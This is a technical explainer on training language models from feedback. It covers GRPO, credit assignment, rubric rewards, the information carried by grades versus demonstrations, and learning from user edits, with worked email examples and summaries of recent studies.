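A score can come from a reward model, a set of software tests or a person's thumbs up. None of these shows directly how to change the model's parameters, because nobody can differentiate a thumbs up. The policy gradient gets around this by differentiating the probability of the attempt instead:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R(y)] = \mathbb{E}\big[(R(y) - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

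R(y) is the score of attempt y, and ∇ log π is the change in the parameters that would make that attempt more probable. The baseline b is a number that doesn't depend on the attempt. Subtracting it makes the update much less noisy but leaves its average unchanged, because the probabilities of all possible attempts must add up to 1, so an equal push on all of them cancels out. If the learner usually scores 8 out of 10, for example, a baseline of 8 means that an attempt scoring 6 is discouraged.

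An older method, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), trains a second network, often as large as the learner, to estimate the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper alternative called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). The learner attempts the same prompt several times, and each attempt's weight, or advantage, is its score relative to the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

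Suppose the assistant writes Ms Okafor's email eight times, and two attempts pass because they have the right date. If a pass scores 1 and a fail scores 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(2 × 6)/8, or about 0.433. Each pass gets a weight of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each fail gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The eight weights add up to zero, and training moves probability from the six failures towards the two successes.

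| Passes out of 8 | Weight on each pass | Weight on each fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

If all eight attempts fail, or all eight pass, every score equals the mean and every weight is zero. (The standard deviation is zero too, so developers add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.) The model learns nothing from the grades, though the drift penalty may still change it a little. A developer could use a fixed baseline instead of the mean, which would give eight failed attempts negative weights, but that would only discourage those answers without indicating a better one.

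Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculated how often this happens. If the learner passes with probability p, a group of eight is unanimous with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. That is under 1% for a problem the learner solves half the time, and 66% for one it solves 5% of the time. They estimate, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's success rates on about 215,000 maths problems, that 44% of groups of eight would produce no learning. Groups of 64 would reduce this to 17% but require eight times as many attempts. Li and colleagues limited their reinforcement learning baseline to moderately difficult coding tasks to avoid unanimous groups.

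Some developers discard unanimous groups and sample more prompts. Others don't divide by the standard deviation, because dividing gives extra weight to problems that the learner almost always or almost never solves. Lambert points out that a rare success on a hard problem then counts for less, although it may be just what the learner needs.

### Which step earned the grade?

In the basic version of GRPO, every token in an attempt gets the same weight. If the assistant finds the right calendar entry but greets the client with "Hey!", and the test checks only the date, the greeting gets the same +1.73 weight as the rest of the attempt. The credit assignment problem is the problem of working out which steps deserve credit or blame for the final grade.

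With enough attempts, the effects of irrelevant choices average out. Suppose four of the eight emails open with "Dear", and one of those four passes, the same rate as in the whole group. The weights on "Dear" add up to zero. But if both passing emails happen to open with "Dear", the total is about +2.3, and training reinforces the greeting even though it is irrelevant. Another group may reverse this, so the problem is mainly noise. The noise gets worse as tasks get longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment, cites a coding setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. In a task that long, if one wrong tool call on turn 3 causes a failure, dozens of sensible later actions can receive the same penalty as the mistake.

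A grade on the final answer also does not directly reward or penalise the reasoning that leads to it. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) concludes that such grades alone do not ensure that a model's written reasoning affects its answer, or that a reader can work out the answer from the reasoning.

One remedy is to grade each step. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version in which a reward model scores every step, and each token's weight is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones. If the scores are +0.5 for searching the calendar, −1 for opening the old entry and +0.5 for writing a clear draft from it, the weights are 0, −0.5 and +0.5. Training then makes only the second step, opening the old entry, less likely. However, it is hard to get step scores reliable enough to use this way.

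A more direct approach is to replay the task. The developer returns to the search results, has the assistant open the old entry in some runs and the newer one in others, and compares the success rates. If these are 20% and 80%, opening the old entry lowers the success rate by 60 percentage points. Replaying takes many extra runs, and the developer must be able to restore the situation exactly, which is hard if the assistant has already sent an email. Zhang proves that without such replays or further assumptions, a log of texts, actions and results may not be enough to tell whether an action helped or hurt.

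Some methods use less compute by estimating a step's value without replaying it. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) describes several, including models trained to predict an agent's progress towards its goal and a language model that reviews each step once the outcome is known. Zhang counts 56 methods published between January 2024 and July 2026, but doesn't rank them because the papers test them in such different ways.

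### Rubrics

A rubric divides the grade by quality instead of by step. In Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, a language model checks an answer against a list of criteria written for that prompt, and the reward is the weighted share that the answer meets:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here c_j is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if not, and w_j is the criterion's weight. Suppose the right date has a weight of 1, a formal greeting 0.7 and brevity 0.3. A short email that has the right date but opens with "Hey!" scores 0.65, and a short one with a formal greeting but the wrong date scores 0.5. Both would fail a test that requires all three.

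Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 3,500 medical prompts and tested it on 1,000 others from HealthBench, which scores answers against rubrics written by doctors.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Rating from 1 to 10, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
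| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

The rubric results come from a variant where the judge reads the criteria and gives one overall rating, which worked better than the formula. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of rubrics, because the test itself uses them and the main experiments used the same judge model for training and evaluation. On multiple-choice science questions, where scores depend much less on the judge, rubrics beat plain ratings by up to 7% in relative terms, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

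Rubrics can also separate answers that would otherwise all get the same grade. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, trained a small model to rewrite search queries. Experts graded roughly 100 rewrites and explained their grades, and the researchers turned the explanations into a rubric for a judge model. They combined the judge's scores with an automatic measure of how well each rewritten query retrieved the answer. The share of groups of eight that contained any difference in score rose from 6.5% with a pass-or-fail reward to 44% with the combined reward, and the model found answers in the top three results up to 6% more often. The method is meant for fields such as finance where no automatic check exists, but the test used public questions with known answers, so it doesn't show how well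 the method works without them.

Rubrics can be useful even when a program can check the answer. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes maths rubrics that penalise bad reasoning steps a check of the final answer would miss.

### Finding what nobody showed

Training on corrections moves the learner towards what the overseer would do. A grade doesn't specify an action, so the learner can discover one that the overseer never thought of, and in some cases could not have performed. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, give the example of Go, where a program that learned from scratch by playing itself beat an earlier one that had begun by imitating human experts. The programs differed in other ways too, but the newer one didn't need human moves to learn to play better than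 human experts.

Self-play in Go suits grading unusually well because every game has a winner, so there are always better and worse moves to compare. An assistant that never tries the right reference code has no correct attempt to compare with its wrong ones.

Grading can sometimes teach a model to solve problems it has never solved, by making it more reliable at the individual steps. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) consider a problem with five steps, each of which the model gets right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, the model solves the whole problem about 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵). If it gets each step right 70% of the time, that rises to about 17% (0.7⁵). They trained models only on single operations in invented algebraic systems, then tested them on chains of two to five operations. The models solved some chains they had never solved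 before training, and their success rate on whole chains closely followed the product of their success rates on the steps. Training also made the models worse at some individual problems.

Wang and colleagues call this a new capability. Whether it is new depends on what success rate counts as having the capability, because a model with a 0.24% success rate would still have about a 27% chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts. For a user who gets one answer, though, the difference between 0.24% and 17% is large.

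### New behaviour or more reliable behaviour?

Researchers often test whether training adds new abilities or mostly makes existing solutions more likely by giving the original and trained models many attempts at each problem. If training adds new abilities, the trained model should solve problems that the original can't solve in hundreds of attempts. If it mostly makes existing solutions more likely, the original should match the trained model given enough attempts.

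In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning on 120 problems from AIME, an American maths competition. Training raised its success rate on a single attempt from 10.0% to 19.3%. But with 256 attempts per problem, the original model solved 61.6% of the problems and the trained one 61.4%. An 8-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern.

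To find the source of the improvement, they then had the original model write the answers, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed. This changed about 4% of tokens, or roughly 250 in an average answer of about 6,200, and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the original model begin with "Alright", as the trained one did, recovered 35%. Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule, to imitate the trained model's pauses to check, cut the success rate to 4.5%.

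So training had done more than make the model favour its most probable answers. Making the model favour those answers without training gave no consistent gain on these problems. The trained model had learned to make better choices at particular points, but it solved no more problems than the original when both had enough attempts. The mixture of the two models solved 67.5% of the problems with 256 attempts, significantly more than the trained model. The mixture's lead over the original could be chance, and Zhang and colleagues say their results don't establish that training created solutions the original could never have reached. Longer training or larger models might give a different result.

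Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, added a few demonstrations where grades had nothing to reinforce. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems that the learner solved only after dozens of attempts or failed to solve in 256. The learner trained on a teacher model's solutions to these problems, then went through reinforcement learning. Across five models, this raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by an average of 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Of the 538 cases in which a model had failed all 256 attempts, 226 became solvable, while 38 other cases that had been solvable no longer were.

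The solutions probably gave the learner its first successes, which grades could then make more common. But the results vary a lot between models. One model, already trained to reason, initially solved almost no competition problems on its first attempt, which is surprisingly low. Some of its improvement may have come from learning to finish answers in the expected form. For another model, Qwen3-8B, ordinary reinforcement learning raised the share of AIME 2025 problems solved within 256 attempts from 12.2% to 36.7%, slightly outperforming the version with the teacher's solutions.

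## How much does the learner find out from one correction or one grade?

In Cai and colleagues' experiment, a few worked solutions helped on problems where hundreds of graded attempts had given the learner little or nothing to reinforce. An obvious explanation is that a worked solution contains more information than a grade. Information theory measures information in bits, where one bit is the amount you learn from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

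Suppose the learner gets a task right with probability p. A pass-or-fail grade then carries an average of

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This reaches its maximum of one bit when the learner passes half the time. It falls towards zero when the learner nearly always passes or nearly always fails, because the grade is then no surprise. A correction carries −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability that the learner gave to the answer the overseer supplied.

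| Pass rate | Bits in a grade | Bits in a correction | Grades that carry as much as one correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.3 | 7 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 10 | about 870 |

The last figure is close to the 1,000 attempts that the learner would need, on average, to get its first pass.

However, the table's two formulas aren't comparable. For a correction, −log₂ p is the surprise in the case where the answer with probability p turns out to be right, while for a grade, H(p) is an average over passing and failing. At a pass rate of 90%, they give only 0.15 bits for a correction and 0.47 for a grade. But a correction can't tell the learner less than a grade, because anyone who knows the right date can also work out whether the learner's date would pass.

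A fair comparison uses averages for both. In the earlier example, the learner gave "12" a probability of 0.7, "14" a probability of 0.2 and "13" a probability of 0.1. Suppose these are also the real chances that each date is right. A correction then carries 1.16 bits on average and a grade carries 0.81. If only two dates were possible, the two signals would carry the same amount, since a thumbs down on one date would identify the other. But if the overseer wants an eight-digit reference code that the learner can only guess, a correction carries 26.6 bits and a grade about 0.0000003. The advantage of a correction therefore depends on how many answers are still possible, which the pass rate alone doesn't determine.

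Finer grades can carry more information. A score from 1 to 10 carries at most 3.3 bits, and reaches that maximum only if all ten scores are equally likely. A preference label, like a pass or fail, carries at most one bit.

### One bit for a whole attempt

A pass-or-fail grade gives the learner at most one bit of information, however long the attempt was, while a demonstration gives more the longer it is. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* estimates that typical training text carries around one bit per token, so a demonstration of several thousand tokens carries several thousand bits.

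The article also explains why the one-bit limit applies to the training update and not just to the grade. In a policy gradient, the update is a weight multiplied by the direction that would make the attempt more probable. A developer can compute the direction from the learner's text before anyone grades it, so only the weight depends on the grade. The update therefore can't contain more information about what the overseer rewards than the weight does, no matter how many parameters change.

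In one experiment, Thinking Machines trained a model on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, the whole run supplied at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. It would reach that maximum only if the model passed about half the time. With a pass rate of 10% throughout, the total would be about 150,000 bits.

If reinforcement learning supplies so little information, a small number of parameters should be able to store it. Thinking Machines tested this with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the model's original parameters and trains a small add-on called an adapter. The smallest ordinary adapter for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has about 3 million parameters, and it learned maths from grades as well as training all the model's parameters did. But in supervised fine-tuning on large datasets, small adapters eventually fell behind, as if they had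 reached their storage capacity. The results are consistent with the estimate but don't show how accurate it is, since 3 million parameters could store far more than 320,000 bits.

The one-bit limit may not apply to other kinds of reinforcement learning. A learner that also trained to predict the results of its actions, such as what a calendar search will return, could learn much more from each attempt.

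*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, applies the same count to long tasks. A model that writes more than 10,000 tokens before it gets a pass or fail receives less than 0.0001 bits per token, compared with perhaps 3 bits per token late in its original training on ordinary text. For tasks that take a million tokens, the essay estimates that a pass or fail provides roughly a millionth as much information per unit of computation as ordinary text does.

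Reinforcement learning has nevertheless produced large improvements in reasoning and coding. The essay suggests that it teaches narrow skills in depth but improves general ability less. The essay also points out that the count doesn't reflect what the information is about. Whether a task succeeded is nearly always worth knowing, but the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board usually isn't.

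### Is the information in a grade more useful?

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) took this idea further by shrinking the adapter until it could store almost no information. Its method, TinyLoRA, trains only a few numbers added to a frozen model. Each number sets how far to shift many of the model's weights at once, in a direction fixed before training.

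In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, was trained on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems on which it began with 76% accuracy. Training only 13 parameters raised its accuracy to 91% with reinforcement learning and 83% with supervised fine-tuning on written solutions. Training 120 parameters raised it to 95% with reinforcement learning and 84% with fine-tuning. Fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning.

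They attribute this to demonstrations mixing what matters with what doesn't. Suppose the assistant writes an acceptable email to Ms Okafor one time in ten, but would write the overseer's exact email only one time in a million. Learning to reproduce that email takes about 20 bits. Only 3.3 of those bits separate acceptable emails from unacceptable ones, while the other 16.6 separate the overseer's email from other acceptable ones, through details such as "Kind regards" instead of "Best wishes". A tiny adapter trained on every word may therefore use most of its capacity on phrasing.

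When the learner trains on grades, the effects of irrelevant choices such as the sign-off average out over many attempts, while the effect of the date builds up. Most of the information in the attempts is noise, but the grades let the learner separate out the signal.

The 13 parameters take up 208 bits. The training run used about 90,000 graded attempts (four at each of 7,500 problems, three times over), which could have supplied up to 90,000 bits. Evidently the model needed only a tiny part of that to improve. Morris and colleagues suggest that it already had the knowledge to solve the problems and only had to change its style, for instance by writing longer answers.

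The comparison needs care for two reasons. First, the theoretical argument assumes that the demonstrations are successful answers of the kind the learner itself writes, but in the experiment the model trained on solutions from the dataset. Fine-tuning may have done worse because the text was unfamiliar rather than because it lacked grades. Fine-tuning the model on its own correct answers would be a better test. Second, the baseline is uncertain. In another group's evaluation, which the paper also reports, the same untrained model scores 88.2% on GSM8K and the 13-parameter version scores 91.8%. That gain is only 3.6 points, so much of the original 15-point gain may have come from adapting to a particular prompt or answer format. Gains on harder tests in that evaluation were larger. For example, the score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 64.6% to 74.6%.

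### Other models and other tasks

In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) tried tiny adapters on ten models. Reinforcement learning with a four-parameter adapter raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, a model without chat training, by 6.9 points on MATH-500. But comparable Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models gained at most 1.9 points with adapters of up to four parameters. The chat version of Qwen2.5-7B, which Morris and colleagues used, gained only 2.9 points even with a full-sized LoRA adapter.

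Kulkarni and colleagues also replaced the policy gradient with a search that used even less information. It tried one setting of the parameters at a time, had the model answer 256 problems, and recorded only how many it got right. That count carries at most about 8 bits, whereas 256 individual grades could carry 256 bits. With up to four parameters, the search generally matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning. So a very crude signal can be enough for a model already close to doing the task well.

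A rise in accuracy is also poor evidence of how much the learner found out from its grades. If an overseer grades each answer by tossing a coin, the grades are as unpredictable as they can be, at one bit each, but they carry no information about which answers are right. When researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random grades, its accuracy on MATH-500 still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct grades, according to the survey *Checking the Checkers* (2026). Llama and OLMo2 models trained on random grades improved little or got worse.

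Researchers disagree about the cause. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes much of the apparent gain to memory of the test problems and adaptation to the prompt's format. The Qwen model could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, while a Llama model could complete only 3.8%. But *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found gains from random grades on newly generated arithmetic problems, so memory of the test can't be the full explanation.

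Mao and colleagues took two versions of the same OLMo-2 model, saved at different points in its original training, and trained both on the same answers with the same random grades. Over 16 runs, the later version gained an average of 13.7 percentage points and the earlier one 2.9. With correct grades, two versions that started at 3.5% accuracy reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs. How much a learner improves therefore depends heavily on what it can almost do already, which its current pass rate doesn't fully measure.

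Evidence from outside maths is weaker. Developers often test models trained on maths with general multiple-choice questions, and take higher scores as a sign that the training carried over. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, re-scored the answers of four such models and the models they were trained from. The average gain was 22.5 points with scoring programs taken from public code, but only 4.0 with a program that read answers from the trained and original models in the same way. Most of the difference arose because the trained models more often put their final answer in a box, which is where several of the programs looked for it. The grades had mostly taught these models a habit that takes very little information to describe. In a larger pair of models, with 32 billion parameters and a different training recipe, almost none of the gain came from format.

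A score can also change behaviour through a very small update outside maths, on tasks without a single right answer. Tcheng and Zhu (2026), in *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime*, used reinforcement learning to train a simulated robot arm to carry objects higher, with a score for height and a penalty for failing the task. Training 256 parameters raised the carrying height by an average of 65 mm on the two training tasks, and the robot still completed them 93% of the time. But Tcheng and Zhu didn't train on demonstrations of high carrying, so the experiment can't show whether scores did this more efficiently than demonstrations would have.

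The robot's success rate on eight other tasks fell from 96% to 54%. The score covered only the two training tasks, so it didn't penalize changes that harmed the others. Applying the update at 60% strength restored the success rate to 93% but halved the gain in height. In Morris and colleagues' argument that a grade picks out what matters, "what matters" can only mean what the grader measured.

### What does feedback reveal about the overseer's goal?

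If the overseer changes "12" to "14" in an email, the learner finds out the date of one meeting. To write the next email well, it needs to know the overseer's general preferences, such as taking dates from the newest calendar entry and greeting clients formally. A signal can give the learner a lot of information about one action but almost none about these preferences.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a way to measure this for almost any kind of feedback. They treat the overseer's feedback as a choice from a set of options, and assume that people tend to choose options that serve their goal. The probability that the overseer chooses option c is

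$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c'))}}$$

where C is the set of options, r is the reward function that represents the overseer's goal, and β is how reliably they pick the best option. The function ψ translates each option into behaviour, because the reward applies to behaviour and not to, say, a button press. With two drafts to choose from and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model. The learner starts with a range of possible goals and uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to those that make the overseer's choice likely.

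| Feedback | What the overseer chose from |
|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every way of doing the task |
| Correction | Every change they could have made to the robot's position at that moment |
| Preference label | The two behaviours on offer |
| Thumbs up or down | The learner's behaviour and the behaviour they expected |

The last row reflects evidence that people grade relative to their expectations. If so, a thumbs down means that the learner's email was worse than the one the overseer had in mind, but the learner never sees that other email.

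Suppose the assistant starts with a 50% probability that the overseer cares only about the date, and a 50% probability that they care about both the date and a formal greeting. Each thing the overseer cares about has a reward of 3, β is 1, and there are four possible emails: formal or casual, with the right or wrong date. If the overseer demonstrates a formal email with the right date, the probability that they care about formality rises from 50% to 66%. The rise is limited because an overseer who cared only about the date would still be formal half the time. If the overseer instead chooses between two drafts that both begin with "Hey!", the probability stays at 50%, whichever draft they prefer.

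But a demonstration tells the learner little about how much the overseer values each feature. The best email has both the right date and a formal greeting, so an overseer who cares about both will usually write that email, whichever feature they value more. Asking them to choose between a casual email with the right date and a formal one with the wrong date would reveal much more about which one matters more to them.

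Jeon and colleagues illustrate the differences with a robot that has to reach a goal in a room with a rug. If a person prefers a route around the rug to one across it, and both routes reach the goal, the robot can rule out that they like it to cross the rug, but it doesn't learn whether they want it to reach the goal. A demonstration rules out more, because the person could have gone anywhere and chose to go to the goal. A correction falls in between. The person nudges the robot off the rug, but every route they could have produced with a nudge still ends at the goal, so the robot learns nothing about the goal's value.

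These inferences depend on knowing which options the overseer considered. If the overseer pasted a company template that begins with "Dear", they may never have considered another greeting, and the assistant would be wrong to infer a preference from it. This mistake is less likely with a preference label, because the learner knows which two drafts the overseer saw.

### Demonstrations early, comparisons later

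Jeon and colleagues compared demonstrations and preference labels in a simulation. The learner had to work out how a simulated overseer valued three colours in grids of 25 by 25 squares. A route's reward depended on the colours of the squares along it. The learner began with a large set of possible valuations and, after each piece of feedback, discarded those that didn't fit. It could make ten requests, each for either the best route between two points or a choice between two routes, and it picked whichever it expected to narrow the set most. Jeon and colleagues repeated this for 50 valuations and tested the results on four new grids.

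Demonstrations narrowed the set quickly at first but soon added little. Comparisons were slower but eventually narrowed it further. A learner that could request either kind did better than one limited to demonstrations, and needed fewer requests than one limited to comparisons. It did best when it asked for demonstrations first, then used comparisons to refine what it had learned.

The likely reason is that a demonstration shows only the best route. Once all the remaining valuations agree on the best route between every pair of points, the learner can't use further demonstrations to distinguish them. It can still use comparisons, because these can involve two routes that the overseer would never take. But each comparison rules out only about half of the remaining valuations at best, so learning from comparisons is slow at the start.

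The result supports a particular order of signals, but the conditions were favourable. Jeon and colleagues counted requests, ignoring that a demonstration usually takes more work than a comparison. The learner also chose its comparisons carefully, whereas a developer who asks about two random drafts may get two that don't differ in any important way. Above all, the simulated overseer never made a mistake. Because the learner permanently discarded every valuation that didn't fit, a single wrong answer could have eliminated the true one.

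## What can be learned from an edit?

The simulated overseer in Jeon and colleagues' experiment always gave the best possible route, but a real user who edits a draft often stops once it is good enough to send. Suppose the user in the email case is in a hurry and changes only the date, so that Ms Okafor receives "Hey! Project review's on Thursday 14 May, catch you there!" The edit fixes the more serious fault but leaves the tone unchanged. How the developer turns the edit into a training signal determines what the learner picks up from it.

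### Three readings of one edit

The edit can serve as any of the three signals that Misra and colleagues describe: a target, a preference or a score.

If the learner imitates the edited email, training raises the probability of every token in it. That includes "14", but also "Hey!" and "catch you there", which the user didn't write and may not have liked.

If the developer uses the two versions as a preference pair for DPO, the upward push on the edited email and the downward push on the original cancel exactly for "Hey! Project review's on", because both versions begin with those words. Training acts mainly on "Thursday 14" and "Tuesday 12", with a small effect on the words after the date because they now follow different text. The learner gets no evidence about the greeting, which is appropriate because the user gave none.

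The third reading treats the amount of editing as a penalty. A common measure is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other. The hurried user replaced two of the draft's ten words, a penalty of 0.2 per word. A more careful user who also wrote "Dear Ms Okafor" and deleted "catch you there" would have made eight changes, a penalty of 0.8. The same draft therefore looks four times worse when the careful user edits it. The penalty also doesn't reflect how much each change matters. The wrong date could make the client miss the meeting, yet it adds only 0.2, while the casual tone adds 0.6.

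### Why imitation suffers from partial repairs

Misra and colleagues analyse the three readings with a simple model of the user. The learner writes a draft y in context x, and the user turns it into y′ with probability q(y′ | x, y), where y′ may be the same as y. The ideal policy π* keeps the average edit cost low without moving too far from the starting model. By this standard, an email whose mistakes nobody notices counts as a good one, because it gets little editing.

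They make two assumptions about the user. One is what they call the balance equation:

$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi^*(y' \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}$$

Under one assumption, if the ideal assistant would write a formal email nine times as often as a casual one, users are nine times as likely to change the casual email into the formal one as the reverse. Pairs of drafts and edits therefore fit the Bradley–Terry model, which justifies using DPO on them. The other assumption is that the user has a probability of at least γ of producing the best response, whatever the draft.

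Together, these assumptions mean that editing brings the text closer to the ideal on average:

$$\lVert q \circ \pi - \pi^* \rVert_{TV} \le (1-\gamma)\,\lVert \pi - \pi^* \rVert_{TV}$$

Here q ∘ π is the distribution of texts after editing, and TV is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. If the drafts are 0.8 away from the ideal, the edited texts are at most 0.08 away when γ is 0.9 and at most 0.72 away when γ is 0.1.

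A learner that imitates edited texts also copies whatever faults the users left in. With enough edits, on the order of log(|Π|/δ)/ε², the bound on its excess cost is

$$\varepsilon + O\big(\min\{\eta D,\ \bar\eta \sqrt{D}\}\big)$$

where D is the distance between the starting model and the ideal, η is the largest value of 1 − γ in any context, and η̄ is a kind of average of 1 − γ over contexts. As before, |Π| is the number of policies the learner could end up with, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. More data makes ε smaller but does nothing to the other term.

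The bound for preference training has no such term. The excess cost is at most ε if the number of edits n is at least on the order of

$$\frac{C_{\text{pref}}\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{\beta^2\,\sigma'(-V)^2\,\varepsilon^2}$$

C_pref is small when the drafts and edits cover the kinds of text that the trained model might write. V limits how far the candidate policies can move from the starting model, and σ′ is the slope of the logistic function. The slope shrinks quickly as V grows, so raising V from 1 to 5 multiplies the required number of edits by about 870. Preference training can make good use of partial repairs, but the guarantee is only practical for fairly modest changes to the model.

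For reinforcement learning on the edit cost, n must be at least on the order of

$$\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta) + C_*^2\, d\, \log(|F|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

F is the set of possible cost functions, and d measures its complexity. C*² is large when the ideal policy often writes things that the starting model rarely writes. If the ideal policy always wrote an email that the starting model writes one time in ten, C*² would be 10. For an email with the eight-digit reference code, C*² would be about 100 million.

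The bounds contain unknown constants, so they can't predict which method will work better on a given task. An example shows why the methods differ on partial repairs. Suppose every draft opens with "Hey!" and users change it to "Dear Ms Okafor" half the time. A learner that imitates the final versions will open with "Hey!" half the time, however many edits it sees. In the preference pairs, every change of greeting goes from casual to formal, so training keeps pushing the learner towards formal greetings.

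Imitation can catch up if the developer repeats it. When users edit the new model's emails in the same way, "Hey!" remains in a quarter of them, then in an eighth after the next round, and so on. Misra and colleagues prove that this procedure approaches the ideal under their assumptions, but they didn't test it. It resembles DAgger, because each round collects corrections to what the learner currently does.

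### Strong and weak users

One experiment tested a single round of training, with language models as the users. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote summaries and emails, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model edited them to fit a hidden list of preferences, such as a question-and-answer style. The list depended on the type of source article, which the Llama model had to infer. A strong user applied the whole list to every draft, while a weak user applied a random part of it each time. Each kind of user produced 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails for training. The test always used the strong user and covered 200 new requests.

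The table gives the mean edit cost, so lower is better. The edit cost can exceed 1 because Misra and colleagues divide the number of changes by the length of the learner's text.

| Training | Summaries, strong users | Summaries, weak users | Emails, strong users | Emails, weak users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
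| Imitation and DPO in one loss | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the three trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Imitation improved the summaries greatly with strong users and hardly at all with weak ones, as expected from the bound. DPO's lead over imitation with weak users is less certain, because the imitation result varied by about 0.19 across three repeats. On emails, DPO did better than imitation with both kinds of user.

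The bounds don't explain why DPO made summaries worse than no training when the users were strong. Models trained with DPO, alone or in the combined loss, tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit. Misra and colleagues cut off the repeated text before measuring the cost, but the training may have harmed the models in other ways.

Combining the losses worked very well on summaries. A plausible reason is that imitation keeps the edited text probable, which DPO alone doesn't guarantee. But on emails from weak users, the combined loss gave almost no improvement.

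The last method in the table keeps the three trained models separate and chooses which one answers each request. It favours the model with the lowest edit cost so far, but gives a bonus to models it has rarely tried. This usually does worse than using the best model throughout, and on emails from strong users it did worse than DPO, but a developer doesn't need to know in advance which model is best. Over the four columns, its largest gap from the best method was 0.16, about the same as for the combined loss, against 0.58 for imitation and 0.87 for DPO. When Misra and colleagues tested the models with a different simulated user, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the ranking by largest gap was the same.

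Misra and colleagues tested no people and leave a human study to future work. This matters because their weak user chooses at random which preferences to apply, so every preference shows up in some of the edits. A hurried person may always fix the date but never the greeting. In that case γ is zero, no pair contains a change of greeting, and preference training can't teach formality either.

### Learning from slight improvements

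A correction only has to be an improvement for a system to learn from it. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012) developed this idea in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* for systems such as search engines. If a search returns pages A, B, C and D in that order and the user clicks on B and D, they would probably have preferred the order B, D, A, C. That is unlikely to be the best possible order, but the system can still learn from it.

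In coactive learning, the system presents a result y, the user returns a somewhat better one ȳ, and the system learns from the difference. The simplest version describes each result by a list of features φ, scores it with a weight for each feature, and presents the result with the highest score. After each round it updates the weights w:

$$w \leftarrow w + \phi(x,\bar y) - \phi(x,y)$$

Suppose the features of an email are the right date, a formal greeting and a formal ending. All the weights start at 0, and the assistant keeps making a mistake until the relevant weight changes. If a user fixes one fault per email, each edit raises one weight to 1, because the features that the original and edited versions share cancel out. After three edits the assistant gets everything right, even though only the last edited email was free of faults.

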